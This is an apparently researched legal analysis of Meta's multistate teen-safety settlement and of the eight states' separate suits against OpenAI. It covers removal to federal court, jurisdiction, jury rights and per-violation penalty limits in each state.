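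The agreement needs the court's approval. Its terms, as the California Attorney General's Office describes them, apply to Facebook and Instagram users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., again with parental control
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
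- an option to see a feed that no algorithm has personalized
- a reply within six hours to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content

Meta must also improve its age checks, pay for an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general, and stop making misleading statements about its safety features. The settlement does not resolve the school districts' claims.

Some of the terms depend on Meta's competitors. If other social media platforms accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour, the night block grows to nine hours, and Meta pays the states up to $5 billion more. Meta has a reason to want this, because it will lose fewer users to strict limits if its rivals have them too. It soon urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures. A court could not have ordered such an arrangement after a verdict against Meta alone. A joint settlement with OpenAI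 could likewise be a step towards the industry-wide rules that OpenAI says it wants.

Attorneys general could join the settlement without having been part of the Oakland case. *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. They include the 33 from the original complaint and the eight who sued in their local courts on the same day. The other ten had sued at some other time or not at all.

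New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. New Mexico already had its award. Florida's James Uthmeier, who also brought the first state suit against OpenAI, called the sum "peanuts". He has a point about Meta's ability to pay, since $17 billion over ten years is less than one per cent a year of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

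### What each figure counts

Most of the confusion about the amount comes from reports that combine guaranteed and conditional payments. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to MLex, plus the $5 billion that depends on its competitors. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, adds the two to get a maximum of $17.1 billion, which California's announcement rounds to $17 billion. A figure of $16.7 billion has also circulated. Its exact basis is unclear, but it is $4.6 billion above the guaranteed sum, so it must include most of the conditional money.

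The Associated Press gave a higher maximum of $18 billion (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*). That figure may include a separate payment of nearly $1 billion to Texas. Canadian Lawyer, which relied on the agency's reporting, counts 48 states, excluding only New Mexico and Florida, while the official lists have 47 and also leave out Texas. This explanation is an inference from the two counts, and lawyers' fees or generous rounding could also explain the gap.

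| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $6 million | Damages for one woman in Los Angeles, from Meta and Google together |
| $375 million | Civil penalties that the New Mexico jury imposed |
| $567 million | Further relief that a New Mexico judge ordered |
| $942 million | New Mexico's total |
| $12.1 billion | Meta's guaranteed payment to the settling states over ten years |
| $17.1 billion | The guaranteed payment plus $5 billion that depends on other companies |
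| $18 billion | The Associated Press's maximum, possibly including Texas |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the payment the highest of its kind, "way higher than opioids" (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*). His claim holds only for payments by individual companies. Three drug distributors together agreed in 2022 to pay up to $21 billion over opioids, and the tobacco agreement was about ten times as large.

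### Joint and separate suits compared

Journalists have drawn different lessons from these results. Levy wrote that "coordinated, multistate lawsuits" against technology companies had "borne fruit", citing the joint settlement. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* calls New Mexico's case the template for the suits against OpenAI. Both views are reasonable, because the eight states' main theory is the one that won in New Mexico, and the largest payment and the most detailed reforms came from states negotiating together.

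New Mexico won between eight and twenty times as much per resident as California, Maine or Alabama. It has about 2.1 million residents, so its award comes to roughly $440 each. California, with about 39 million, will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, or roughly $40 to $55 each. Maine's $56 million is about $40 per resident, and Alabama's $117 million is about $23.

The 47 settling states have around 285 million residents. At New Mexico's rate per resident, Meta would have owed them roughly $125 billion, and it guaranteed them about a tenth of that. If Maine had expected to win as much per resident as New Mexico, a trial would have had a higher expected payout than settling at any chance of success above roughly nine per cent.

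The calculation makes trials look better than they are. Meta can appeal against New Mexico's award, and a higher court may reduce it. Penalties differ between states, and so do judges' attitudes towards large ones. Meta would also fight $125 billion in judgments much harder than it fought the first one. The calculation also leaves out the changes to Instagram and Facebook, which the settling states expect within months and which Bonta considered far more important than the money. Attorneys general in 47 states took the settlement, presumably because they thought a trial was riskier, or the reforms more valuable, than the New Mexico figures alone would suggest.

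New Mexico was also faster, getting its verdict almost five months before the joint plaintiffs' trial opened, even though it had sued after them. The other suits in state courts don't suggest that such courts are generally quicker. Seven states and the District of Columbia had filed in their own courts in October 2023, and none is known to have won a verdict before the settlement nearly three years later. New Mexico's speed probably had more to do with its particular court and how well prepared its case was than with suing in a state court.

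The cases also differed in their facts. New Mexico's investigators had used accounts posing as children to show how predators approached them. The joint case focused on addictive design and data, where harm is more gradual and its cause is easier to dispute. A jury in New Mexico might therefore have been harsher on Meta even if the state had sued with 30 others.

The results were also connected. Meta negotiated with the 47 states after losing in New Mexico, and that loss must have raised the price of a settlement. It is impossible to tell by how much, because the Los Angeles verdict came a day later and the joint trial added pressure too. If New Mexico had joined the common complaint in 2023, the states might have gone into the Oakland trial without any state having won a verdict. New Mexico's success on its own therefore probably helped the states that sued together, so it is misleading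 to treat suing alone and suing together simply as competing approaches.

The October suits against OpenAI resemble the parallel suits filed against Meta in 2023 more than they resemble New Mexico's case, which made a narrower accusation and was backed by its own investigators. The eight states can copy New Mexico's legal theory, but they will need similarly strong evidence to expect a similar verdict.

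The states that sued Meta in their own courts in 2023 were able to join the same settlement as the states in the joint action. All eight states that sued OpenAI in October had signed that settlement seven weeks earlier, so they had just seen that a state can sue alone and still settle with the others.

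## How a state keeps its case in state court

A defendant can move a case from state court to federal court without the plaintiff's consent if the federal court could have heard it originally. This is called removal. OpenAI removed Florida's suit in July 2026, but a federal judge sent it back in September. By early December, the press had not reported a removal in any of the eight October suits. OpenAI may have decided not to repeat an argument it had just lost. But reporters easily miss notices of removal, which are routine filings, and the deadline may not have passed in some of the cases.

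### Removal step by step

For example, to move West Virginia's suit from Mason County Circuit Court to federal court, OpenAI would file a notice in the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, which covers Mason County. The notice is a short statement of why the federal court has jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the case, with the state-court papers attached. No judge has to approve it. Once OpenAI gives a copy to the county court's clerk, the state judge must stop work on the case until a federal judge returns it.

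The county where a state sues determines which federal court a removed case goes to, so a state that chooses its county also chooses, within limits, which federal judges might rule on the removal. Florida sued in Highlands County, so its case went to the federal court in Fort Pierce. Breckenridge reported that it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, whom President Trump appointed in 2020.

OpenAI has 30 days to file a notice of removal after the state formally serves it with the complaint. If West Virginia served OpenAI on October 14, the day it sued, the deadline was November 13, but service often takes longer. OpenAI removed Florida's suit on July 2, 31 days after Florida filed it, which was in time unless the state served the company on the day it filed. A second 30-day period can open later if an amended complaint or some other document reveals a federal ground for the first time. West Virginia's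 lawyers would therefore have to avoid revealing a federal ground in anything they write during the case.

The state would respond with a motion to remand. It has 30 days to object to a procedural mistake such as a late notice, but it can object to a lack of jurisdiction at any time before final judgment. OpenAI has the burden of showing that the federal court has jurisdiction. If it can't, the judge must send the case back and may order OpenAI to pay the state's expenses from the removal. In *Martin v. Franklin Capital* (2005), the Supreme Court held that judges should ordinarily award lawyers' fees only if the party that removed the case had no objectively reasonable basis for doing so. Florida asked for its costs and fees under that standard.

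OpenAI usually could not appeal an order sending a case back to state court. If a federal judge sends a case back for lack of jurisdiction, federal law bars higher courts from reviewing the order, even if the judge was wrong. However, a company that moved the case to federal court under the Class Action Fairness Act can ask an appeals court to review the order, and one that relied on the federal-officer statute can appeal without permission. The bar saves a state from years of argument over which court should hear its case. It also means that no appeals court will uphold Florida's victory in a ruling that other judges have to follow.

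### Diversity of citizenship and class actions

Federal courts can hear a case under state law if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. If a West Virginia parent sued OpenAI in Mason County over a child's death, OpenAI would probably have the case moved to federal court on this ground, called diversity of citizenship. It could not do the same when the attorney general sues on the state's behalf, because a state is not a citizen of any state. The Supreme Court treated this as settled law in *Postal Telegraph Cable Co. v. Alabama* in 1894.

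Courts look past the named plaintiff when a state has no stake of its own, but a state that seeks penalties for its treasury and an injunction to protect the public clearly has one. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that West Virginia is suing in name only, for particular consumers whose citizenship should count. The argument is somewhat stronger against Arkansas, which also wants refunds and damages, but it is still unlikely to succeed. In *AU Optronics v. South Carolina* (2012), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes West Virginia, looked at South Carolina's price-fixing suits as a whole and found that the state was the real plaintiff, although it had asked for restitution for consumers.

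The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, which Congress passed to bring large consumer cases into federal court, defines a class action as a case filed under the federal class-action rule or a similar state rule. Attorneys general do not sue under such rules, so OpenAI would probably struggle to use the act to move their cases. A suit about everyone in West Virginia who used ChatGPT could easily meet the act's other requirements, which are at least 100 class members, more than $5 million at stake, and at least one class member from a different state than one defendant. The Fourth Circuit relied on the act's definition in *West Virginia ex rel. McGraw v. CVS Pharmacy* (2011) when it held that a case brought by an earlier West Virginia attorney general belonged in state court. He had accused pharmacies of overcharging for generic drugs, under the state's consumer-protection act among other laws.

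The act also covers "mass actions", in which 100 or more people propose to try their claims for money together. Makers of LCD screens cited this provision to try to move a price-fixing suit by Mississippi from state to federal court. Mississippi wanted restitution for its own purchases and those of its citizens, so the companies argued that the citizens, who numbered far more than 100, were the real plaintiffs. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014). It held that the 100 people must be actual plaintiffs, not just people who might benefit from the suit. Mississippi was the only plaintiff, so its suit was not a mass action.

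After *Hood*, a company has little chance of removing an attorney general's consumer case by recasting it as a case brought by consumers.

### Federal law inside a state claim

Federal courts can also hear cases that arise under federal law, whoever the parties are. A plaintiff largely controls this by choosing which claims to bring. If West Virginia sues only under its own law, OpenAI cannot move the case to federal court by raising a federal defence. The Supreme Court held in *Caterpillar v. Williams* (1987) that this is true even if both sides agree that the defence is the only real issue. OpenAI may well argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, or that a federal statute shields the company from liability. State judges would decide those arguments, and the US Supreme Court could review their final decision.

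Florida drafted its complaint with this rule in mind. The state disclaimed any federal claim and explained that it cited federal statutes "only to underscore public policy and standards". The October suits follow the same general plan, and the first page of California's later complaint cites only California statutes.

A disclaimer helps, but it does not guarantee that a case stays in state court. Some claims under state law cannot succeed unless a court first answers a question of federal law, and a few of those belong in federal court. The leading case is *Grable & Sons v. Darue Engineering* (2005). The federal tax agency had seized land from Grable, a Michigan company, and sold it to Darue. Grable later sued Darue under Michigan property law to get the land back. It argued only that the agency had sent notice of the seizure by certified mail when a federal statute required delivery in person.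 The Supreme Court allowed Darue to remove the case to federal court.

The *Grable* test has four parts. The state claim must necessarily raise a federal issue, the parties must actually dispute that issue, the issue must be substantial, and federal courts must be able to take such cases without upsetting Congress's intended division of work between federal and state courts.

OpenAI used this kind of argument when it tried to remove Florida's case. It focused on one of the ten counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In Count IV, Florida accuses OpenAI of violating the state's consumer-protection statute by collecting data from children under 13 without the parental notice and consent that rules under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) require. OpenAI argued that this count arose under federal law however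 Florida labeled it, and that applying COPPA to AI services raised a novel question. That count alone could have been enough to move the whole case, because a federal court with jurisdiction over one claim can usually hear closely related state claims too.

Florida moved for remand on July 10. Its motion called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous," "preposterous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). More usefully, it argued that COPPA supplied only one of several theories under the Florida statute. The state also alleged deception about safety warnings, product testing and reliability, none of which depends on children's privacy rules.

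That reply is strong for the lawsuit as a whole and weaker for Count IV. If the count rests entirely on the COPPA rules, Florida must prove a breach of them to win, so the count raises a federal issue, which OpenAI disputes. The last two parts of the test are much harder for the company to meet. In *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), the Supreme Court explained that an issue is substantial if it matters to the federal system as a whole, and that a question does not qualify merely because no court has answered it. *Grable* concerned the federal government's ability to collect taxes and depended on the meaning of one provision, while Count IV depends heavily on facts about how ChatGPT collects data. Federal courts can still decide how COPPA applies to chatbots when a state or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which wrote the rules, sues under COPPA itself.

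The division of work between state and federal courts also favours Florida. State consumer and injury claims often borrow federal standards in areas such as drugs, food and lending. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families sued a drug company under Ohio law and relied partly on federal labelling rules to prove negligence. The Supreme Court kept the case in state court, and in *Grable* it explained that a different result would have brought a great many ordinary state cases into the federal courts. OpenAI could respond that Congress gave those families no right to sue under the federal drug law, whereas COPPA expressly lets attorneys general sue in federal court, which suggests that Congress wanted states to enforce COPPA there. But this is a weak basis for moving a claim under a state statute, because COPPA permits states to bring federal claims and does not require them to.

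The parties finished their written arguments on July 31, and Florida won. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10 that the judge had found no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law. The judge also ruled out complete preemption, a doctrine under which courts treat any state claim in a field as federal because a federal statute has replaced state law there. The Supreme Court has recognized it for very few laws, including the one on employee benefit plans. Dickerson also reported that the ruling covered Florida's consumer-protection claims against both OpenAI and Altman.

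### Whether children's privacy rules put the eight states at risk

The Florida decision does not bind the federal judges who would rule on the eight October suits, because they sit in four appeals regions, none of which includes Florida. Precedents in those regions also vary on how much federal law a state complaint can contain.

Arizona, Idaho and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit, where the law is favourable to states that want to stay in state court. In *Nevada v. Bank of America* (2012), Nevada had sued the bank under the state's deceptive-practices statute for misleading homeowners who wanted easier mortgage terms. The complaint referred to a federal mortgage program and to federal debt-collection law, but the Ninth Circuit held that these references did not make the suit a federal case and sent it back to state court.

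Arkansas, Iowa and Nebraska have more reason for caution because they are in the Eighth Circuit. In 2020, that court held that a suit by pet owners against makers of prescription pet food belonged in federal court. The owners had sued in a Missouri court under Missouri law, but their complaint relied too much on federal food and drug law to stay there. OpenAI's lawyers would certainly cite that decision if any of the three states had built a claim on COPPA.

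The owners eventually got back to state court by amending their complaint to remove the references to federal law. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a federal court loses jurisdiction when a plaintiff drops the federal part of a case, even after removal. Attorneys general can use the same route. If a paragraph about COPPA kept Iowa's case in federal court, Iowa could delete it and return to state court, though it would lose some months and one argument.

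Citing federal children's privacy rules therefore weakens a state's position slightly, because it gives OpenAI the best ground for removal it is likely to find. A state can often leave those rules out. West Virginia could allege that collecting a child's data without asking the parents is unfair, and let a state judge decide whether that meets the state's own definition of unfairness. Arkansas, Montana and Nebraska need COPPA less than Florida did because they have their own statutes on minors' data or online services for minors.

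A failed removal can still help the defendant by delaying the case. Florida's case spent about ten weeks in federal court, during which the Highlands County judge could not act on it. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reported the state's request for an injunction against new OpenAI models, which reached the county court less than three weeks after the news of the remand. Florida might have made the request sooner if OpenAI had not removed the case. OpenAI would have had a plausible reason to remove the October suits just to delay such requests, although a judge who knew of the Florida ruling would be more likely to make it pay the state's costs.

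### The federal-officer ground

OpenAI has one more route to federal court, which Congress created to stop hostile states from obstructing the federal government's work. A federal official sued in state court over official acts can remove the case to federal court. The statute extends this protection to private parties "acting under" a federal officer, and since 2011 it has covered suits "relating to" such work. A company must show that it was helping carry out a federal task, that the suit is connected with that task, and that it has a plausible federal defence. Unlike in ordinary removals, the federal issue can come from the defence, so a state gets less protection from drafting its complaint carefully.

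OpenAI does work for the federal government. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. But the core of West Virginia's case concerns what OpenAI told the public about a consumer product, and no federal officer directed that. A company also does not act under a federal officer just by obeying federal rules, however closely an agency watches it. The Supreme Court unanimously held this in *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), where smokers had sued in an Arkansas court, under the state's deceptive practices law, over the marketing of "light" cigarettes. Philip Morris said that it had tested its cigarettes under the FTC's detailed supervision.

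OpenAI is more likely to seek a move to federal court over the allegations about AI agents than over those about children. If it had tested its models' hacking skills for a federal agency, it could argue that a claim about the tests, such as Iowa's separate count, related to federal work. It would need evidence that the agency had asked for the tests or controlled them. Cooperation with officials on safety would probably not be enough.

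Even a weak federal-officer argument can cause long delays, because the company can appeal if it loses. In *BP v. Baltimore* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the appeals court must then also review the company's other grounds for removal, including ones it could not have appealed separately. Baltimore had sued oil companies over climate change in 2018, and the dispute over which court should hear the case lasted until 2023. OpenAI could have raised the federal-officer ground to try to get its COPPA argument before an appeals court, but the accounts of its removal of Florida's case mention only COPPA and preemption.

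### Why multidistrict litigation cannot reach these cases

Keeping a case in state court also keeps it out of multidistrict litigation. A panel of seven federal judges decides which related cases to group before one judge, but it has no power over cases in state courts. In 2025, the panel grouped the copyright suits against OpenAI in a New York federal court.

If OpenAI removed all eight October suits, the panel could group them at OpenAI's request before any of the eight federal judges ruled on remand. One judge, possibly in California, would then decide whether all eight cases returned to state court. OpenAI would probably prefer this to eight separate arguments if it expected a sympathetic judge, and the process could take months even if the states won. Grouped cases must return to their original federal courts for trial, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998),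 but most end before then. In 2022 Congress exempted states' federal antitrust suits from this kind of grouping, but not their consumer-protection suits.

State courts have their own ways of combining related cases. Bernard and Hendrix reported that many of the private suits over harm from ChatGPT are now combined in a single California proceeding, which the lawyers expected their four new cases to join. California's judges can add cases filed in San Francisco or Los Angeles to that proceeding, but not cases filed in Boise or Topeka. The judges in the eight states can talk to one another and share schedules. Only the US Supreme Court has authority over all of them, and it does not manage trials.

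### Whether the eight could have shared one state court

Removal law does not explain why the states sued in eight separate courts. If they had sued together in one state court, under state law alone, OpenAI would have found the case about as hard to remove as West Virginia's, because the states would still not have counted as citizens, a class or 100 plaintiffs.

The main obstacle is personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. A company has to answer any claim in a state where it is "at home", normally where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In other states, it has to answer only claims connected with what it does there.

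In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), a Montana woman had died in a crash in Montana after the tread came off one of her Ford's tires. Ford objected that it had designed, built and first sold the car in other states. The Supreme Court held that Montana's courts could hear the case because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana and the crash happened there. By the same reasoning, Montana's courts can hear the state's claims about a chatbot that OpenAI offers to Montanans. Florida cited its millions of ChatGPT users for this reason. It also described the role of each OpenAI company and of Altman, because a court needs jurisdiction over each defendant separately.

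The second decision limits when one state's courts can hear claims from residents of another. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court of California* (2017), more than 600 people sued over the blood thinner Plavix in a California court. Most came from other states and had neither bought the drug nor suffered harm from it in California. The US Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear their claims, even though they were nearly identical to the Californians' claims. If Kansas joined Iowa's suit, an Iowa court would likewise have trouble hearing Kansas's claims, because they concern Kansans who used ChatGPT in Kansas.

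Florida's complaint says that all five OpenAI companies it names were formed in Delaware and are based in San Francisco, so courts in Delaware or California could hear claims against them wherever the claims arose. Kansas courts may be able to do the same. The Supreme Court held in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) that a state can require companies to accept its courts' jurisdiction over any claim against them as a condition of registering to do business there. Kansas's highest court had already read the state's registration law as imposing that condition in 2006. Whether this would work against OpenAI depends on which of its companies have registered in Kansas and whether the state's courts still follow the 2006 decision.

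A suitable court would still have had to agree to hear other states' claims. Under an old rule, courts do not enforce another state's penal laws. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), when it refused to help Wisconsin collect a judgment for penalties against a Louisiana insurer. Civil penalties for deceiving consumers also punish a wrong against the public, so OpenAI could argue that a California judge should refuse to award them to Nebraska. Modern courts might reject the comparison, but the eight states would have risked a large part of their case by relying on that. Some of their statutes may also authorize the attorney general to sue only in the state's own courts.

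Their status as governments gives states another reason to sue in their own courts. *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019) protects a state from being sued in another state's courts without its consent. A state that chooses to sue there gives up some of that protection, because the defendant can usually bring related claims against it in the same case. It also has to accept the other state's procedure and appeals, and judges who rarely see its statute may end up interpreting it. An elected attorney general from Idaho would have had a hard time explaining to voters why a San Francisco judge should interpret Idaho law.

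The practical alternative to eight state courts was therefore one federal court, most naturally the one in northern California where 33 states had sued Meta. The states would have needed a federal claim, because they cannot bring only state-law claims in a federal trial court, and OpenAI cannot move such a case there. COPPA could have supplied one, as it did against Meta, but it protects only children under 13, and much of the public case against ChatGPT concerns teenagers and adults. A federal judge may decline to hear state claims that greatly outweigh the federal one. Under COPPA, a state must also normally notify the FTC before suing, the FTC can intervene, and no state can start a COPPA case against a company while the FTC has its own pending.

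## What a state gains by suing alone

Two of the four attorneys general who spoke at the Iowa Capitol on October 14 explained why the states had sued separately. Bird cited each state's own consumer-fraud law, and Hilgers wanted Nebraskans on the jury that would measure the harm to Nebraska. Stanton (2026), in *Nebraska Joins Lawsuit Accusing OpenAI of Harming Children*, also reported Hilgers's reason and added that he wants the case to stay in state court.

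In Opsahl's account, Kobach gave no reason for filing separately. He mentioned the opioid and tobacco lawsuits as examples of attorneys general coordinating their work. Otherwise he mainly argued against waiting for Congress, where he thought many members were unwilling to restrain AI companies. One joint lawsuit would have met that concern as well as eight separate ones. His office does not generally object to joint work either. Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, a law firm's account of enforcement in Kansas, reports that the office joins multistate efforts "where scale warrants", and few targets are larger than OpenAI.

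The most common explanation comes from the commentator Zweifel-Keegan, who wrote that by filing individually the attorneys general "aim to try these cases before local state juries". He attributed this aim to all eight, but only Hilgers is known to have stated it.

The full argument for suing separately is that local juries favour the state, a state's own judges apply its statute, penalties add up from one state to the next, and each office controls its own trial date and settlement. The first two points build on what Hilgers and Bird said, while the others are inferences from how such cases usually work. Each point counts as a gain only if it is better than what the states could have had in a joint federal action, their most practical alternative.

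### Whether a jury will decide these cases

The US Constitution guarantees civil juries only in federal court, so each state has its own rule. Most states follow an old English division between courts of law, where juries sat and the remedy was mainly money, and courts of equity, where judges sat alone and issued orders such as injunctions. An attorney general's consumer-protection suit usually asks for both money and an injunction, so state courts have had to decide whether to treat it as a case in law or in equity.

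The jury argument does not hold for Iowa. Under section 714.16 of the Iowa Code, the Consumer Fraud Act, the attorney general's civil suits "shall be by equitable proceedings", which means a judge decides them without a jury. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld that rule in *State of Iowa, ex rel., Attorney General of Iowa vs. Travis Autor* (2023). According to Justia's *State ex rel., Attorney General*, the state had accused Autor and two companies of deceptively advertising and selling stem cell and exosome therapy. It sued them in Polk County District Court, where it has now sued OpenAI. Autor and the companies demanded a jury, and the trial judge refused.

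On appeal, the defendants argued in the *Autor Brief* (2022) that juries had historically decided both fraud claims and governments' suits for statutory penalties. The State of Iowa (2022) answered that there was no right to a jury because the legislature had created these suits as equitable proceedings. The justices unanimously agreed with the state. They looked at the "essential nature" of the proceeding rather than the remedy, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's summary, *Attorney general remedies under Iowa Consumer Fraud Act are equitable not legal*. *Right to a jury does not apply to Consumer Fraud Act claims* (Laird, 2023) explains that the court saw the act as a way to compensate victims and prevent fraud rather than to punish.

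The *Autor* case also shows that attorneys general don't always want juries. The businesses accused of fraud asked for one, and the state opposed it. The opinion lists Bird, who had taken office that January, among the state's lawyers. Bird was beside Hilgers when he spoke of a Nebraska jury, but her own case will almost certainly go to a judge.

Hilgers may not get a jury either. In *State ex rel. Douglas v. Schroeder* (1986), the Nebraska Supreme Court appears to have found no right to one when the attorney general seeks an injunction and penalties under the Consumer Protection Act. Hilgers's own lawyers seemed to treat civil penalties as equitable when they sued Nfluence over the sale of a "Nebraska Game Day Experience", because they asked for an injunction, refunds, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". A court could ignore that phrase as common boilerplate, but the precedent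 is harder to set aside.

Arkansas has a better chance of getting a jury trial. In 2012 a Little Rock jury found that Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson drug company, had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act in marketing the antipsychotic Risperdal, and the judge then set the penalties. Arkansas's negligence and defective design claims against OpenAI improve its chances because juries traditionally decide such claims for damages. Its public nuisance claim helps less because a judge decides whether to order an end to a nuisance.

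Adding a negligence claim would help Iowa less. A jury could decide that claim if the state asked for damages, but the judge would still decide the consumer-fraud claim and any penalties. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that Florida also wants a jury trial. Florida's negligence count gives it a firmer basis for one than a consumer-protection claim alone might.

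Kansas courts have let juries decide whether a business deceived a customer, at least when the customer sued. But Kansas law forbids "unconscionable" practices where most states forbid unfair ones, and it leaves unconscionability to the judge. Kobach could therefore get a jury for his deception claims but not for his unconscionability claims. In West Virginia, a judge without a jury heard the state's consumer-protection and nuisance claims against opioid makers in 2022, before the companies settled. Whether the state would get a jury is less certain in Arizona, Idaho and Montana, where it may depend largely on whether the trial judge thinks the suit mainly seeks money or an injunction.

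States outside the group have sued alone under different jury rules. Law360 reported that Texas also chose state court. Texas has recognized a right to a jury in some of the attorney general's suits for consumer-law penalties since *State v. Credit Bureau of Laredo* (1975). California's November suit includes accusations of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). But the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that neither side has a right to a jury when the government seeks injunctions and penalties under the state's main consumer laws, so California evidently had reasons other than a jury for suing in its own court.

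A joint federal action would have given several of the eight states a stronger right to a jury. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that in federal court a jury must decide whether a defendant is liable for civil penalties, although the judge sets the amount. Federal law governs that right even when the claim comes from a state statute. But the jurors in a joint case in northern California would have been Californians, which is a drawback for Hilgers.

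If he lost the fight over removal, the case would stay in the federal court for Nebraska, which draws its jurors from the state. He could then get both a firm right to a jury and local jurors. Suing separately secures local jurors only if the case has a jury, which is less likely in the state court he prefers.

### Whether local jurors would help

The states are more confident that local juries favour them than the evidence justifies. A New Mexico jury imposed a heavy penalty on Meta, but the judge in the same case then ordered the company to pay a larger sum. A Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta a day after the New Mexico verdict, in a case where no state or local government was a party. The verdicts show that jurors in two places blamed technology companies for harm to young people, but not that jurors are harsher than judges or that a state does better before a jury of its own residents.

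Opioid litigation, which Kobach mentioned, also suggests that a state with a strong case does not need a jury to win a large sum at trial. Oklahoma tried its case against Johnson & Johnson before a judge in 2019 and won $465 million, although the state's highest court later overturned the award.

Hilgers has a reasonable point about community standards. Nebraskans may understand better than Californians what Nebraska parents took OpenAI's assurances to mean. Nebraskans are also likely to see a San Francisco company as an outsider. But many jurors will have used ChatGPT without trouble, and some will rely on it at work. OpenAI's lawyers could ask them whether they had ever believed ChatGPT was always right or always safe.

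Jurors in a state trial court usually come from the county where the court sits, so a Nebraska jury would come from Buffalo County, not from Omaha or Lincoln. Mason County, where West Virginia sued, has only about 25,000 residents. An attorney general can consider local opinion when choosing a county, but in a joint action only one or two states could have made that choice.

### What a state gains from its own judges

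By suing separately in its own courts, a state has its statute interpreted by those courts instead of a federal court. Bird's reason for suing separately was that each state could use its own law, but a joint federal action would also have allowed that, as it did against Meta.

A federal judge applying state law has to predict how the state's highest court would read it. If that court has never considered a question, the federal judge may hesitate to extend the law to a new subject. Iowa's count on AI agents is an example, because Iowa's courts have had little reason to decide whether consumer law covers a company's laboratory tests. A federal judge could ask the Iowa Supreme Court for an answer but would not have to. An Iowa trial judge can decide the question directly, and a decision by the Iowa Supreme Court would settle it for later cases.

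This advantage is real but limited. The statutes of Arizona, Idaho, Montana and West Virginia encourage judges to look to federal decisions about unfair and deceptive practices, so a judge in Boise and a judge in Oakland would read many of the same decisions. State judges also don't always side with their attorney general. The trial judge in Arkansas's Risperdal case ordered Janssen to pay about $1.2 billion, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned all of it in 2014.

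State courts also have the final say on state law, so a win or a loss there matters more. Nebraska's courts could reject a California federal judge's narrow reading of the state's design code in a later case. But if the Nebraska Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading, Hilgers would be bound by it in every later suit unless the legislature amended the code.

### What one violation can cost

The maximum penalty per violation ranges from $2,000 under Nebraska's general consumer statutes to $40,000 in Iowa. The table lists the maximum under each state's general consumer-protection statute, along with some increases and higher amounts under other laws. The second column shows who would likely decide the consumer-protection claim, leaving aside any added claims for negligence or other damages.

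| State | Judge or jury | Maximum per violation | Increases and other statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Uncertain | $10,000 if willful | None known for older or younger victims |
| Arkansas | Jury likely on liability, judge on the amount | $10,000 | Another $10,000 if the victim is older or disabled |
| Idaho | Uncertain | $5,000 | None known in the attorney general's suits |
| Iowa | Judge | $40,000 | Another $5,000 if the victim is 65 or older |
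| Kansas | Jury likely on deception, judge on unconscionability | $10,000 | Another $10,000 for protected groups, including older and disabled people and veterans |
| Montana | Uncertain | $10,000 if willful | $7,500 under the Consumer Data Privacy Act |
| Nebraska | Probably a judge | $2,000 | $50,000 under the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act |
| West Virginia | Probably a judge | $5,000 if repeated and willful | None known for older or younger victims |

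Arkansas, Iowa and Kansas can request higher penalties for violations against older people and some other groups, but not against children as such. Stan reports that Arkansas has asked for its full $20,000 when a violation hurt an older or disabled person. The maximum for the same violation against a 14-year-old who isn't disabled is $10,000, even though the states have presented the suits mainly as a defence of children. Kansas could ask for a similar increase, but accounts of its suit don't mention one.

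Nebraska is the exception because its design code, a statute written to protect minors, allows a maximum penalty 25 times what the state could get for the same violation under its general consumer statutes. To get that penalty, Nebraska would have to show that the code covers ChatGPT and that OpenAI broke one of the code's specific rules.

Arizona, Montana and West Virginia must prove willfulness to get the penalties in the table, which makes the whistleblowers' accounts more valuable in those states. A false statement could support an injunction, but for a penalty the state would need evidence of what OpenAI knew or, in some states, should have known.

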